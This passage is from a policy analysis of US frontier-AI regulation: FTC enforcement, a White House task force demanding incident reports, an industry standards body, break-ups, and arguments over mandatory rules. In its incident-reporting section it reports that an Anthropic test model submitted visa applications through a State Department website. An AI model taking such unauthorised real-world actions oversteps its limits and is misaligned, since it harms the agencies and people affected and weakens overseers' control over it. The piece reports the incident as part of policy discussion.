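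The FTC could easily pursue a developer that told customers a model had passed a test the developer never ran. A missed board meeting under the White House Accord would be harder to pursue, because few people choose a chatbot based on whether such meetings happen and the companies agreed only to "aim" to hold the meeting. The FTC could hardly accuse a company of breaking its word if it had promised nothing about safety. It could still call the company's conduct unfair, but would have to show that the conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.

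The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must obtain an order, often through a settlement, and can then seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty for violating it, about 9% of Facebook's revenue in the previous year and three times the EU's maximum percentage for AI developers. The FTC can therefore impose very large fines for broken promises, but the process took seven years, and Facebook's share price rose when news of the settlement emerged.

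The FTC's investigation of AI companies may matter mainly for what it uncovers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the investigation covers possible unfair or deceptive practices and consumer risks, and that the FTC is expected to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has promised to enforce existing laws strictly, but a later chairman could drop the investigation.

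### Incident reporting that is "not optional"

Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that declared incident reporting "not optional" in October. In one of the incidents behind that statement, an Anthropic test model submitted 19 visa applications through a State Department website in August and another in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them. The article says that reports of the new requirement did not specify how the government would monitor compliance or what sanctions it might impose.

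The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build a system for companies to report break-ins, safeguard failures and other problems. The task force is also considering whether existing liability law could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing.

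Companies may well obey the White House's demand, because the government buys their products and controls their exports. The demand goes further than California's law in one respect. The visa applications apparently harmed nobody, so they might not count as a critical incident in California, but the White House still wanted to know about them. The demand lacks a published definition of an incident, a known penalty and a court that could review it. A future president could also abandon it without asking Congress.

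### The standards body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to test frontier models before release. The body could also slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Under this form of supervised self-regulation, the industry would supply most of the money, since large-scale testing needs expensive computing and staff, but the government would oversee the body and independent technical experts would work there. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Scripps News) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a similar agency that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

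The version that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took up dropped the government oversight. Their Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. But Stan found that its enforcement powers were still unsettled in late September, and the founders had apparently not launched it by the start of December.

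Certifying auditors could still be useful, since a common list would at least exclude incompetent ones. A state could require developers to hire from the list while reserving its own right to remove names. That would restore some of the public supervision in Hassabis's plan without a new federal agency. It would also give three competitors influence over who may inspect the rest of the industry, unless outsiders controlled the certification.

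### Break-ups and wider access to compute

Some critics of concentration would rather change the structure of the industry than regulate how firms behave. They might separate cloud businesses from AI developers or give more people access to chips. SB 53 sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster for California. Such measures could lower prices, give customers more choice and reduce a few companies' political influence, but they would not require developers to test a model before releasing it.

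Breaking one frontier developer into two, or renting cheap compute to new ones, would add competitors to the AI race, which could make it more dangerous. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, when teams don't know their own or each other's capability, the risk of disaster is 60% with five teams, 67% with six and 80% with ten. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions.

Separating a developer from its cloud business would not change the number of frontier developers. If Google had to sell DeepMind, for example, DeepMind would have to rent computing capacity, and Google would no longer own a competitor of Anthropic, one of its cloud customers. A supplier without a competing model would be a more credible judge of a developer's conduct, although it would still want to keep the developer as a customer. Public computing could also help safety if universities and independent testers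 used it to examine models instead of training new ones.

Break-ups are hard to win in court. In September 2025 an American judge who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised search refused to order the company to sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. The FTC lost its case against Meta two months later. A safety rule, however, can apply to a company without a court first finding that it is a monopolist.

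### The case against mandatory rules

House Speaker Mike Johnson says Congress is "less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier" to understand AI, and he wants the companies to work out standards alongside the government. The EU AI Act gives some support to the worry that lawmaking is too slow for AI. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine a developer of general-purpose models until August 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a federal proposal that would override state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia wants states to be able to respond to new risks, but Fiefia's remark applies equally to fixed state rules.

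Agencies can acquire some of the expertise they lack. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, has hired researchers from leading AI companies and tests models before release. But its access depends on the companies' consent, so it does not show that a government's expertise would survive a hostile relationship with them. California avoided much of the need for expertise by requiring companies to write their own frameworks. Such a rule, like one that requires prompt reports of serious incidents, does not need rewriting whenever a new model appears.

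The industry's main economic argument is that different rules in every state would slow AI adoption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. States enacted 131 in 2025, and few of those concern frontier safety, so the estimate is of little use for judging the cost of SB 53.

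Better evidence of lost innovation comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. That law applied to small developers as well as large ones. The frontier laws apply to very few businesses, so they should suppress much less innovation, but the study is a good reason to keep their compute and revenue thresholds from covering smaller firms over time.

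Opponents also warn that regulation would help China catch up, but how much it would help depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework or submitting to a yearly audit need not delay a model. A compulsory 30-day government review before release would use up about a quarter of the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for the best closed models over open-weight ones. Developers could keep working on the next model during the review, so the delay would not grow with each release. An open-ended pause would use up much more of the lead. China itself has required security assessments for many AI services before public release since August 2023, mainly to control political content, and its companies have continued to produce strong models.

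Laws are harder to enforce against companies outside a country's reach. Crowell & Moring notes that the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in those states. But a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American assets. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them elsewhere. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use and finds none adequate against a capable government determined to evade them.

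Voluntary schemes have the same gap, and domestic law at least covers the companies that train most of today's leading models. Closing the gap would take an international agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has called for "binding international safety rules", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies for the coming year. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but neither government has signed even the voluntary Paris call.
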